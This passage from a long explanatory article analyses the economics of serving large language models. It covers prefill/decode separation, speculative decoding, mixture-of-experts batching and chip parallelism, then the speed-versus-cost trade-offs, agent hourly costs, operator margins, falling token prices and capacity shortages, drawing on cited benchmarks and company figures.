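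It is less obvious that the separation saves money. Sisodia notes that, according to vLLM's own documentation, separation does not by itself raise total output. It lets operators control separately how long users wait for the first token and how steadily the rest arrive. The arithmetic for Kimi is also consistent with there being no gain in total output. With separate racks, a request needs 1 millisecond of prefill on one and 0.5 + 868/b milliseconds of decode on the other. The total never drops below 1.5 milliseconds, however large b becomes, which is the same floor as with chunked prefill.

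In measurements, separating the stages still usually does better. Patel and colleagues found that, for DeepSeek's models, it raised output per chip at almost every speed on Nvidia hardware. On AMD's MI355X it helped only with large batches, probably because the chip's software was less mature. The Splitwise paper, which describes one of the first systems to separate the stages, reported 2.35 times the output at the same cost and power. These gains must come from things the ideal model leaves out, such as stages that interrupt each other and chips that suit one stage better than the other. The gains depend on the whole set-up, so a figure from one system is a poor predictor of the gain in another.

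**Speculative decoding.** A chip can't normally write several tokens per reading of the weights, but it can check several. Speculative decoding uses this in four steps:

1. A small, fast model proposes the next few tokens, for example four.
2. The large model processes all four in one pass, with one reading of its weights, and calculates the probability it would have given to each.
3. The software accepts each token in turn with probability min(1, P/Q), where P is the large model's probability for that token and Q is the small model's.
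4. At the first rejection it discards the rest and draws a replacement, with a correction that favours tokens the small model had underrated.

The correction makes the output follow exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written everything itself. If the software accepts each token with a probability of 80%, a typical rate in Erdil's tests, four proposals yield on average

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 ≈ 3 tokens

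per reading of the weights. Many newer models have the proposing part built in, under the name multi-token prediction.

Checking four tokens for one user is much the same work for the chip as writing one token for each of four users. Speculative decoding therefore uses the same spare capacity as batching, leaving less for additional users. On the H100, four proposals per user would reduce the critical batch size from about 300 users to about 75. With more users than that, arithmetic is scarce, and the chip uses some of it to check guesses that are then discarded.

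*AgentSpec* (2026) measured this with AI agents that write code. With one instance at a time, a leading version of the method was more than 2.5 times as fast as ordinary decoding. When the software allowed more than 32 instances at once, the method was slower than ordinary decoding, so its advantage disappeared well before the simple calculation suggests. Epoch AI is more optimistic and assumes that decode output triples at a given batch size. The gain for whole requests is then 1.6 to 2 times, because prefill doesn't benefit.

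### Why mixture-of-experts models need larger batches

Most layers of a mixture-of-experts model such as Kimi contain many separate blocks of weights, called experts. For each token, a small component called a router selects a few of them, 8 out of 384 in Kimi's case. This greatly reduces the arithmetic but not the amount of weights the chips have to read, because different users' tokens go to different experts, and the chips must read every expert that any token in the batch needs.

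For a large batch, the reading time is still pN/B, with N as the total number of weights. The arithmetic time is only 2Nₐb/C, where Nₐ is the number of weights used per token. The two are equal at

b* = (pC/2B) × (N/Nₐ).

Kimi uses 32 billion of its trillion weights per token, so N/Nₐ is about 31 and b* is about 310 × 31, or close to 10,000. Pope uses the same rule in the Dwarkesh Podcast lecture and adds that operators tend to double or triple the result because real chips fall short of their ratings.

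This seems to conflict with a turning point of 870 users partly because b* counts tokens per reading of the weights, rather than users, and chunked prefill supplies most of those tokens. Each user brings eight input tokens for every output token, so an average step with 870 users handles 870 output tokens and about 7,000 input tokens. Most of the remaining difference comes from the arithmetic that relates tokens to one another, which b* leaves out.

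With only a few users, a mixture-of-experts model has an advantage, since the chips can skip the experts that nobody needs. Suppose each token uses one expert in s, and tokens select their experts independently and at random. A batch of b tokens then needs, on average, a share of the experts equal to

1 − (1 − 1/s)ᵇ.

For Kimi, s is 48. One token uses 2% of the experts in a layer, a batch of ten uses 19%, a batch of a hundred uses 88%, and a batch of two hundred uses over 98%.

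This reduces the 580-fold saving calculated earlier, which assumed that the rack reads all 500 gigabytes even for a lone user. It would need to read only about 16 gigabytes for each token, so on ideal chips the saving from one user to 870 is only about 20-fold. Real chips also have a 5-millisecond delay per token, and the saving is large again because the whole batch shares that delay. With all of Epoch AI's corrections included, a lone user would occupy the rack for about 5 seconds, compared with about 3.4 milliseconds each for 4,500 users. This 1,500-fold difference is in line with Pope's remark that costs can be a thousand times worse without batching. No operator would give one user 72 chips, though, and the difference would be smaller with fewer chips.

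Ranjan, Teru and colleagues (2026) tested ten mixture-of-experts models in *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* and found that neighbouring tokens in a text share many of their experts. In Kimi K2.5, four successive tokens needed about 23 different experts per layer, compared with about 30 if each token's experts had been chosen independently. Because of this overlap, speculative decoding adds less overhead with small batches than earlier work had predicted, and several of the models gained most from it with a single user. The overlap helps much less with large batches, which need nearly every expert anyway.

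A mixture-of-experts model therefore needs more simultaneous users than a model that uses all its weights, as Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) also concludes. Each expert in effect has its own batch. *Heterogeneous LLM Serving with General-Purpose Processing-Near-Memory for Retrieval-Based Sparse Attention* (Ham, Bae and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with 256 experts that uses 8 per token. A batch of 8,192 tokens gives each expert only 256 tokens on average. All 8,192 conversations need memory for their caches, so memory can run out before the experts are busy.

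Operators deal with this by putting different experts on different chips, a method called expert parallelism. Kimi has 384 experts per layer, so each of the rack's 72 chips holds five or six of them for each layer. At each layer, a chip sends the intermediate results for its users' tokens to the chips that hold the selected experts. Those chips run their experts on everything they receive, then send the results back. Each chip therefore reads only its own experts and uses them to serve users across the whole rack.

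An operator could instead divide the rack into nine groups of eight chips, each with a full replica. Each group would have only a ninth of the rack's bandwidth, so reading the weights would take 7.8 milliseconds per token rather than 0.87. Each group would also need 870 users to reach the lowest cost, or about 7,800 for the rack. Spreading one replica over all 72 chips reaches the same cost with a ninth of the users, and each user gets an answer sooner.

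Spreading experts across chips creates a lot of traffic between them. If some experts are used more than others, the chips that hold them fall behind while the rest wait. According to Pope, connections inside a rack are about eight times as fast as those between racks. If experts were spread evenly over two racks, half of the traffic would have to use the slower connections. A single layer's experts therefore usually stay within one rack, which is one reason Nvidia has gone from 8 closely connected chips to 72.

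At 60 tokens a second per user, Patel and colleagues measured almost three times as many tokens per chip in a 72-chip rack as in an eight-chip machine with similar chips. At 130 tokens a second, the rack had no advantage, because batches were so small that eight chips were enough. Shan, Quilici and Chen estimate in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (2026) that running DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, costs about 16 cents per million output tokens on Nvidia's GB300 racks at 50 tokens a second per user. The 8-billion-weight model is one two-hundredth of that size, but a lone user running it on a single H100 would pay about 17 times as much per token.

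## Why run many copies side by side rather than one very fast copy?

A rack that generates 50 tokens a second for each of 400 users produces 20,000 tokens a second in total. If 399 of those users leave, the last one gets faster answers, but far fewer than 20,000 tokens a second, because the tokens must still be generated one after another, each passing through the model's layers in order. An operator can speed this up by splitting each layer's work among more chips, but the chips then have to exchange results, which takes longer as more chips are added.

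### Splitting one replica across more chips

Erdil works out the limit by adding G, the number of chips that together hold one replica, to the single-chip model. Each chip keeps 1/G of the weights of every layer, so reading the weights and doing the arithmetic take 1/G of the time. But each chip then has only part of a result, and the chips must combine their parts before the next multiplication can start. A typical layer has four multiplications that must run in sequence, so the chips must exchange data four times per layer.

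How long an exchange takes depends on how many chips take part. The efficient way to split a large table of weights across G chips is along both its rows and its columns, treating the chips as a square grid. Each exchange then involves only the √G chips in one row or column. They pass their partial results around the group once to add them up and once more to distribute the total, which takes 2(√G − 1) hops from chip to chip. Erdil estimates that a hop takes about one microsecond.

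Let D be the number of layers, times the exchanges per layer, times the duration of a hop. Then

time per token = 2D(√G − 1) + max(pN/GB, 2Nb/GC).

The best batch size is still the critical one, at which reading and arithmetic take equally long. If R stands for pN/B, the time a single chip would need to read all the weights, this simplifies to

time per token = 2D(√G − 1) + R/G.

More chips shrink the second term but increase the first. Setting the derivative to zero gives D/√G = R/G², so the number of chips that minimises the time per token is

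G* = (R/D)^(2/3).

Llama 3 70B is a model from Meta with 70 billion weights in 80 layers. At two bytes per weight on H100 chips, R is 42.4 milliseconds and D is 0.32 milliseconds, so G* is 26. The table shows the formula's results for other numbers of chips, with about 300 users per replica in every row. The last column compares the chip time per token with the minimum.

| Chips per replica | Exchanges (ms) | Reading (ms) | Tokens per second for each user | Relative cost per token |
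|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 21.2 | 47 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 5.3 | 154 | 1.2 |
| 26 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 235 | 2.6 |
| 72 | 4.8 | 0.6 | 186 | 9.1 |
| 200 | 8.4 | 0.2 | 116 | 41 |

Eight chips give about two thirds of the top speed for 20% more than the minimum cost. Past 26 chips, the service gets both slower and more expensive. The last rows are too pessimistic, because an operator using that many chips would replace the ring with a branching arrangement that needs fewer hops. The best number of chips rises with the size of the model, from 11 for a model with 8 billion weights to 79 for one with 540 billion.

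At the fastest setting, D√G equals R/G, so the exchanges take nearly twice as long as the reading. The chips spend a little over a third of their time on reading and arithmetic, so each token costs almost three times the minimum. The exact multiple is 3 − 2/√G*, which is 2.6 for Llama 3 70B and approaches 3 for very large models.

### Why top speed costs far more than three times the minimum

Many customers would probably pay three times the minimum cost for the highest possible speed, but Erdil calls the simple model's prediction of that price unrealistic, because the model counts the delay of each hop but assumes the connections between chips can carry unlimited data. Every user in the batch adds to the data the chips must exchange. To keep the exchanges short, the operator has to reduce the batch below its critical size, so fewer users share each reading of the weights.

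Erdil's fuller model includes this, the fixed delay in starting each exchange, and the gap between chips' rated and actual performance. It searches over batch sizes and numbers of chips to find the lowest cost at each speed. The resulting curve is called a frontier because an operator on it can't make the service faster without making it more expensive.

For Llama 3 70B with one-byte weights and speculative decoding, one point on the frontier has seven chips serving 136 users at 107 tokens a second, for 27 cents per million tokens. The highest speed the model allows is 189 tokens a second, with 24 chips serving a single user. At Erdil's price of $2 per chip-hour, that user would pay about $70 per million tokens, or about 260 times as much for less than twice the speed. Most of the difference arises because one user pays for all the chips. Ten users could probably share them at nearly the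 same speed for about $7 per million tokens each, which is still 26 times the 27-cent price.

In the simple model, the minimum time per token for a large AI model is roughly 3 × D^(2/3) × R^(1/3), where R is proportional to the number of weights N, and D is proportional to the number of layers, which tends to grow as N^(1/4). The minimum time therefore grows as N^(1/6) × N^(1/3) = N^(1/2), so it is about ten times as long for a model with a hundred times as many weights.

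This rule agrees surprisingly well with measurements. In 2022 Reiner Pope and colleagues at Google reported best times of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token for versions of the PaLM model with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. Starting from the first figure, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. It also fits the speeds at which leading services ran three sizes of Llama in 2024. Erdil warns against reading too much into this fit, because the simple model omits several effects that should slow large models down further, and these apparently cancel out. The fuller model could match the speed of the fastest service for Llama 3 70B only on the assumption that the service used speculative decoding or something similar.

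### What benchmarks show

SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* measures the frontier for a much larger model on newer hardware. It covers August 2026 runs of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, on one of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. The runs replay the work of coding agents, and the token counts include both input and output.

| Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second per chip | Cost per million tokens |
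|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6,234 | $0.083 |
| 50 | 4,579 | $0.11 |
| 75 | 3,152 | $0.16 |
| 100 | 2,273 | $0.23 |
| 150 | 1,247 | $0.41 |

Generating tokens five times as fast costs five times as much per token. Early gains in speed cost less than later ones. Going from 30 to 50 tokens a second raises speed by two thirds and the cost per token by about a third, while going from 100 to 150 raises speed by half and the cost by four fifths. There is no result for 200 tokens a second.

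A user at 150 tokens a second takes up 25 times as much of a chip as a user at 30, because each token takes five times as much chip time and the user gets through tokens five times as fast. The hardware that runs one copy at 150 tokens a second could instead run about 25 copies at 30, which together would produce five times as many tokens.

Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports November results for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's latest rack system, from MLPerf Endpoints, a set of benchmarks run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The system produced 48,928 tokens a second when serving 1,536 requests at once, or 32 for each request. With five requests, it produced 804 tokens a second, or 161 for each. If both runs used the same set-up, cutting the number of simultaneous requests from 1,536 to five made each one about five times as fast but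 reduced total output by a factor of 61.

That condition may not hold, because the article describes the two systems only as the same "platform class". The first figure fits well with another result in the same round. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, gives provisional figures for Kimi K3 on 32 Vera Rubin chips, fewer than half of a rack. Output is 41,414 tokens a second for 1,024 requests. At 1,536 requests, output is only 18% higher, while the wait for the first token nearly doubles, from 4.7 to 9.2 seconds for the slowest tenth of requests, as one would expect of a single system near its limit.

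The loss at five requests is much greater than any in SemiAnalysis's table, probably because the two benchmarks vary different things. SemiAnalysis takes the best of 27 configurations at each speed. A system set up for a thousand or more requests is mostly idle when it handles five, and an operator who wanted to sell 161 tokens a second would set it up differently and fill it with more users. The factor of 61 therefore reflects idle hardware more than it reflects speed.

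Running as many copies as possible isn't ideal either, because it can delay responses, and few people would wait nine seconds for a chatbot to start answering. Nexithon Technologies recommends measuring goodput, the number of requests per second that meet every target for delay. Goodput can fall while total output is still rising, because the system accepts more requests than it can finish on time. MLCommons (2026) suggests that operators adjust the balance during the day, serving many users at once in the daytime and giving each one more speed at night.

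New chips improve the whole frontier. Koparkar reports that Vera Rubin produced more than ten times as many tokens per watt as the previous generation, GB300, at a benchmark-measured speed of a little over 50 tokens a second per user. For a different model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, NVIDIA reports a gain of up to 30 times at 160 tokens a second.

These numbers may be compatible with Erdil's estimate that each earlier generation made tokens only about 25% faster at the same cost, even though the two seem to clash. Near a chip's top speed, the frontier is so steep that a small gain in speed at a fixed cost corresponds to a huge gain in output at a fixed speed. A comparison at 160 tokens a second may largely reflect how little the older system can produce so close to its limit.

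### Fast and slow tiers

Companies sell different points on this curve as different products. mlechner's *The Economics of LLM Inference* reports that in February 2026, Anthropic's fast tier for Claude Opus 4.6 offered about 2.5 times the speed for three times the price. Both tiers use the same weights and differ only in batch size and request priority. Prices include a profit margin, so they aren't direct evidence of cost, but a premium of this size is roughly what one would expect from SemiAnalysis's measurements.

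OpenAI and Google sell a cheaper batch service that returns results within 24 hours. Here, a "batch" is a file of requests that a customer submits together, not the group of conversations a chip processes in one step. Since nobody is waiting for an immediate reply, the operator can run the requests in the largest groups that fit in memory, and at hours when the chips would otherwise be mostly idle.

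It is hard to estimate how much customers will pay for speed. Erdil supposes that a token's value rises with some power of how fast it arrives, and finds that a power of about 3 best explains what services offered in 2024. A token that arrives twice as fast would then be worth eight times as much. A customer with those preferences would value Anthropic's fast tokens at nearly 16 times the ordinary ones and would happily pay triple the price. Yet Anthropic kept selling the standard tier alongside the fast one, so many of its customers presumably care much less about speed, and some, such as those who leave an agent to work overnight, may not care at all.

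### Chips built for speed

The approximate formula for the minimum time per token, 3 × D^(2/3) × R^(1/3), also shows how much better chips would help. Doubling the memory bandwidth halves R and shortens the time by about 21%. Halving D, the delay of the exchanges, shortens it by about 37%.

The company Groq designed its chips to reduce the time spent reading weights. They keep the weights in memory on the chip, beside the arithmetic units, with a bandwidth of up to 80 terabytes a second compared with the H100's 3.3. Because speed in the formula grows with the cube root of bandwidth, the predicted speed-up from this 24-fold advantage is only about 2.9-fold. Erdil found that Groq was two to three times as fast as the fastest service on Nvidia chips in 2024.

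But each of these chips holds only about 230 megabytes, so Llama 3 70B at one byte per weight needs more than 300 of them, and Kimi K2.6, at 500 gigabytes, would need nearly 2,200. Groq arranges its chips as a pipeline, in which each group of chips holds a few layers of the model and passes its results to the next. With a single user, only one group would be working at any moment. So even hardware built for speed needs many users at once to be economical.

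Cerebras makes a single chip out of an entire silicon wafer, so data that would otherwise travel between chips stays on one. According to mlechner, OpenAI has used Cerebras hardware to offer a coding model at 1,000 tokens a second. mlechner puts the advantage of such chips over an H100 at five to ten times, which is more than Erdil's comparison showed for Groq, but the chips cost more to make and developers have to adapt their models to run on them. For these reasons, mlechner places them above the ordinary fast tiers in both price and speed.

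Nvidia now combines both kinds of hardware. Mitchell (2026), in *NVIDIA puts Vera Rubin into production for AI inference*, reports Nvidia's claim that a Vera Rubin rack with Groq 3 LPX reached 3,400 output tokens a second with contexts of 100,000 tokens. The rack was running Gemma 4 31B, and Kimi K3 has about ninety times as many weights. By the square-root rule, a model of Kimi K3's size that used all its weights for each token would run at about a tenth of that speed. Kimi K3 uses only some of its weights for each token, so it might run faster than that.

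### Tasks whose steps must follow one another

Many slow copies get more work done per dollar than a few fast ones, provided that the work divides into parts that don't wait for each other. Answering a million people's questions divides perfectly. A single large task usually divides only in part, and a formula known as Amdahl's law gives the consequence. If a share s of the work must happen in sequence and n copies split the rest evenly, they finish the task faster than one copy by a factor of

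1/(s + (1 − s)/n).

If a tenth of the work is sequential, ten copies are about five times as fast as one, a hundred are about nine times as fast, and no number of copies can be ten times as fast. Doubling the speed of each copy halves the time for both the sequential and the parallel work, so faster copies become more valuable once a task has as many copies as it can use.

Extra copies can sometimes help with the sequential part by trying different approaches at once. This raises the chance that one attempt succeeds, but it doesn't make any single attempt faster. It works best when there is a reliable way to recognise success, such as a test that a program must pass.

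Agents produce long chains of dependent steps. An agent fixing a program, for example, has to see which test failed before it can decide what to change next. According to NVIDIA (2026), some of the recorded coding and office tasks in MLPerf Endpoints include 300 or more successive responses from the model. If each of 300 responses took 500 tokens, the agent would spend 50 minutes writing at 50 tokens a second, or about 17 minutes at 150, not counting the time to run the tests. A thousand more copies could fix a thousand other programs in those 50 minutes, but they couldn't finish this one much sooner.

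## What does one more copy cost to run?

Running a coding agent for an hour costs about $11 at the list price of a leading model in November 2026, and about $1.50 with a cheap open model. Either sum is tiny compared with the cost of training. It is also well below most programmers' hourly pay, though the gap narrows if someone has to check the work. But unlike the cost of one more copy of a word processor, it isn't close to zero. And when chips are scarce, the real cost of running another agent can be far above what the operator pays for the chips.

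### An hour of an agent's work

An agent works in rounds. In each round, the model reads the task and everything that has happened so far, writes a command or some code, and waits while another program runs it. The result becomes new input for the next round. Companies that sell access by the token therefore charge one price for output, another for new input, and a much lower one for cached input, which is text whose KV cache the operator has kept from an earlier round.

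Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of new input and $40 per million tokens of output (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). Cached input costs 20 cents per million tokens (Vonk, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*). For a typical coding agent, Epoch AI assumes 25,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens, with four fifths of the input cached. It also assumes that users want at least 35 tokens a second. An agent writing continuously at that speed produces 126,000 tokens an hour.

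Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that $300 buys about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6, plus the accompanying input. That is $12 per million output tokens, of which $4 pays for the output itself.

| | Tokens in an hour | Claude Fable 5.2 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 126,000 | $5.04 | $0.50 |
| New input | 630,000 | $5.04 | $1.01, with cached input |
| Cached input | 2,520,000 | $0.50 | (included above) |
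| Total | 3,276,000 | $10.58 | $1.51 |

Real agents can cost more than the figure in the table. In *Two Meters*, a developer who writes as paddo (2026) priced more than 9,000 rounds of coding work from ten days of logs. On Fable 5.1, the previous version, a round cost 26 cents and produced about 1,200 output tokens. At 35 tokens a second, that comes to $27 an hour, or about $22 at the new prices, which are a fifth lower. This is twice the table's figure, mainly because the contexts were much longer. Judging by the logs, the agent reread about 250,000 cached tokens in every round.

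On the older Fable 5, this rereading made up 67% of the developer's costs, and output made up 12%. For long-running agents, the price of cached input can therefore matter more than the price of output. TechSpot's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1, cuts cached token pricing by 75%* reports that Anthropic cut the price of cached tokens from $1.00 to $0.25 per million in September.

These hourly figures assume the agent is always writing. An agent that spends half its time waiting for tests to finish costs about half as much per hour.

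### Compared with training and with human labour

OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost about $5 billion. At the rate in the table, the same money would buy about 470 million hours of Fable 5.2, which is only enough to run 54,000 agents day and night for a year. One more agent costs almost nothing compared with training, but all the agents together can easily cost as much.

If a programmer costs an employer $80 an hour, an agent at $11 or even $22 an hour is much cheaper, provided it gets as much done in that time. Some agents in 2025 did not meet that condition on longer tasks. According to estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, discussed on the forum Hacker News, GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks of about 45 minutes, but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at the limit of what it could do, more than a person would have cost, and it failed half the time.

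Those models are now old, and nopinsight objected at the time that the cost of any given level of ability was falling quickly. The pattern may still hold for each new model working at the limit of its abilities. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* notes that harder tasks often require more steps, and that this cost, unlike the cost of training, isn't spread across more users.

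Failures and checking also change the comparison. If an agent's attempt costs a, a person's check of the result costs h, and a share q of attempts succeed, then each success costs on average

(a + h)/q.

If an attempt costs $11, the programmer's 15-minute check costs $20, and half of attempts succeed, each success costs $62. Making the agent free would lower that to $40, but raising its success rate to 90% at its present price would lower it to $34. At these prices, a company gains more from a more reliable agent than from a cheaper one.

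Agents are still unreliable at some work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it sets for employees, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. An agent's low hourly cost is therefore a good guide to savings only on tasks that the agent can finish and a program can check.

### What the operator pays

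Prices include a profit margin, or sometimes a loss, so they are only indirect evidence of what it costs to run a model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published more direct evidence from 24 hours of service, starting at noon on 27 February 2025. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) reports that the company used an average of 226.75 machines, each with eight H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the machines cost $87,072 for the day.

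In that time, the chips processed 608 billion input tokens, 342 billion of them from cache, and generated 168 billion output tokens. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* lists R1's prices per million tokens as 14 cents for cached input, 55 cents for new input and $2.19 for output. At those prices, the whole day's traffic would have brought in $562,027.

Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* gives DeepSeek's theoretical profit margin as 545% of cost. This equals 85% of revenue, the basis companies usually use for gross margin. DeepSeek's actual revenue was much lower because its website and app were free, it charged less for its V3 model than for R1, and it gave customers discounts at night. Still, the company needed only about 15% of the theoretical revenue to pay for the chips.

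The account also gives the cost of one busy instance. Dividing the whole bill by the output gives 52 cents per million output tokens, including the cost of reading the input. Each user received about 21 tokens a second, so an hour of continuous writing cost DeepSeek about 4 cents. A user who kept an instance busy for one minute a week would have cost DeepSeek 3 or 4 cents a year. The marginal cost of a light chatbot user is therefore close to that of ordinary software, though this isn't true of an agent that works all day.

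Benchmarks of newer hardware also put the cost of running an agent well below its price. SemiAnalysis measured a cost of 8 to 11 cents per million tokens for Kimi K3 at ordinary speeds, so the 3.3 million tokens in the table would cost about 27 to 36 cents. An hour of Kimi K2.6 sells for $1.51, even though K3 is nearly three times as large.

The gap is too large to take at face value. Epoch AI guesses that Moonshot sells Kimi K2.6 at close to cost, while OpenAI keeps about half of its revenue as gross margin. The benchmark's rack is fully loaded all the time, whereas a real service has quiet hours, spare machines for peak demand, and often older chips. The benchmark's recorded agent sessions may also reuse more cached text than Epoch AI assumes.

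Company accounts include these extra costs. Epoch AI cites a gross margin of 40% for Anthropic in 2025, which means running costs of 60 cents per dollar of revenue. The figures for MiniMax imply about 72 cents, and those for Z.ai about 33 cents. Established software companies typically spend a total of 20 to 30 cents per dollar of revenue to deliver their product.

Anthropic's position seems to have changed a lot in 2026. According to its filing, less than a third of its computing bill in the first half of the year went to serving customers, which works out to at most 18 cents per dollar of revenue. If the split was the same in the third quarter, the figure was still below 20 cents. An hour of Fable 5.2 billed at list price would then cost Anthropic about $2 to run.

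These figures exclude costs such as customer support, which gross margins include, and they may also exclude what cloud companies spend on running Claude. Accounting may also explain part of the drop from 60 cents. Yet even if the true figure for 2026 were twice as high, Anthropic would keep a much larger share of each dollar than it did in 2025.

### How fast prices fall

In early 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on a set of difficult science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The comparison comes from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), which summarizes a longer Epoch AI report.

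*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell fastest when a level of performance was new, at 66% a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. One possible reason is that a company can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

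Part of the fall therefore comes from shrinking profit margins rather than lower running costs. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two. They first estimated that the price of a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year among the best-value models. Then they looked only at models with public weights. Anyone can run these, so a company that charges much more than cost will lose customers to another host. After dividing by the fall in hardware prices, they were left with a fall of about 3-fold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms.

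In an earlier version of their work, Gundlach and colleagues explain why it matters for forecasts whether prices fall because of competition or technical progress. Competition can lower prices only until they reach cost, while technical progress may continue to lower them. Their method assumes that open models sell at close to cost, which may not hold, since hosts also charge for speed. *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists the same standard price from Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, though their costs presumably differ, so the method would not work for that model.

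Economists who study the whole market find slower price declines. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses weekly data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch easily between models, and finds that the price of a given quality fell by about 70% a year. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates how list prices depend on capability across hundreds of models, and finds that the list price for a given capability fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026.

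| Study | What it measures | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a benchmark score | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark score, best-value models | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhang and colleagues | Price of a given quality on OpenRouter | 3.3-fold |
| Zhu | List price per token at a given capability | 1.7-fold |

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. A customer who needs a particular score and always switches to the cheapest model that reaches it gets something like the 13-fold decline. Zhu's figure describes the typical price across everything on sale and excludes discounts such as those for cached tokens. It also has a wide uncertainty range, from about 10% to 60% a year. Zhu found no clear fall in the price of a completed task, but the data can't test the 13-fold figure because they cover only 14 of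 the 87 models that Epoch AI found to be the cheapest at some performance level.

Zhang et al. and Zhu agree that almost all of the decline in prices comes from new models. Companies rarely cut the price of a model they already sell. Running another copy of the same model will therefore cost a customer about as much next year as it does today, but a cheaper model will probably be able to do the same work by then.

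### Why spending rises all the same

Total spending is price times quantity, so it rises whenever the quantity grows by a larger factor than the price falls. If the price drops to a third and people use five times as much, they spend two thirds more. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after a nineteenth-century argument about coal. Axios' *AI's compute wars* applies the term to AI. Zhang and colleagues report that weekly use on OpenRouter rose from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. Revenue there grew about twelvefold over a typical leading model's first year.

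Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, gives OpenRouter figures of 7.3 trillion tokens for agents and 1.4 trillion for people. Agents mostly process text they have already read, and processing it again is cheap per token but not free.

Customers also spend the savings on better models and longer reasoning. The average list price of models on sale rose slightly during the period Zhu studied, even as the price of a given capability fell. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark on then-current models had stayed level or risen. Paddo cites one such comparison from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in which Fable 5.1 at its highest effort setting wrote 1.7 times as many tokens as Fable 5. The cost per task rose from $3.14 to $3.69, despite the cheaper cache.

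### When the chips are full

One more instance costs what the operator pays for chip time, as long as the operator can rent another chip at the usual price. If every chip is busy and no more are available, the new instance has to take the place of another. Its cost is then the value of the work it displaces, which economists call its opportunity cost.

An agent that uses $2 worth of chip time an hour costs little more than the electricity to run on a chip that would otherwise be idle. On a full chip, it might displace an agent whose user would have paid $11, which the operator then loses. The displaced work may also be on a different model. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimates that the same set of chips could run either 30 to 60 million Fable 5 agents or 1.9 billion DeepSeek V4 Pro agents, so each Fable agent displaces about 30 to 60 cheaper DeepSeek agents.

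AI companies can use the same chips to serve customers and to do research and training. DeepSeek used 278 machines at the busiest time of the day for which it published figures, and moved some of them to research and training when traffic dropped at night. Anthropic also schedules training around peak hours, according to a source quoted by Axios. A company that can do this has few idle chips, so serving a customer even at night uses chips that could have gone to research or training.

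Anthropic ran short of computing capacity in the spring of 2026. Axios reports that customers faced outages and usage limits, and that OpenAI promised to double its own limits after Anthropic capped use during peak hours. A company short of capacity could raise prices until demand matched its supply of chips, but many customers pay a flat monthly fee, so running another instance costs them nothing extra. The company rations their use with quotas instead. In September, paddo collected complaints from subscribers who had used up a five-hour allowance in 15 to 20 minutes. One user reported that five Fable 5.1 agents running together used up the allowance in 16 minutes, and that eight used it up in 8 minutes.

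Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the world's capacity to run a model like Kimi K2.6 was growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens was growing about 10-fold. The capacity estimate is based on trends in chips and memory. The demand estimate is much less certain because it relies on token counts from Google and an estimate of the worldwide total. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the models producing those tokens are, or how much of the growth comes from small ones. Longer contexts and changes in price also affect the comparison.

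The estimates of current demand and supply were even less precise. Demand was estimated at between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The newest Nvidia chips could supply from 500 million tokens a second, if every request had a very long context, to 20 billion, if requests were short. Depending on the mix of requests, there could have been plenty of capacity or already too little.

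Li later estimated, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, that capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, which makes the imbalance smaller. If capacity started at five times demand and demand kept growing 10-fold a year, demand would catch up after about two years at Li's rate of supply growth, compared with about 18 months at the earlier, lower rate.

Epoch AI expected a chip shortage to raise the price of tokens from large models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. Anthropic has instead cut its prices since then, for cached tokens in September and for all Fable tokens in November. But it also makes heavy use of expensive short-term computing contracts, which is what one would expect if chips were scarce.

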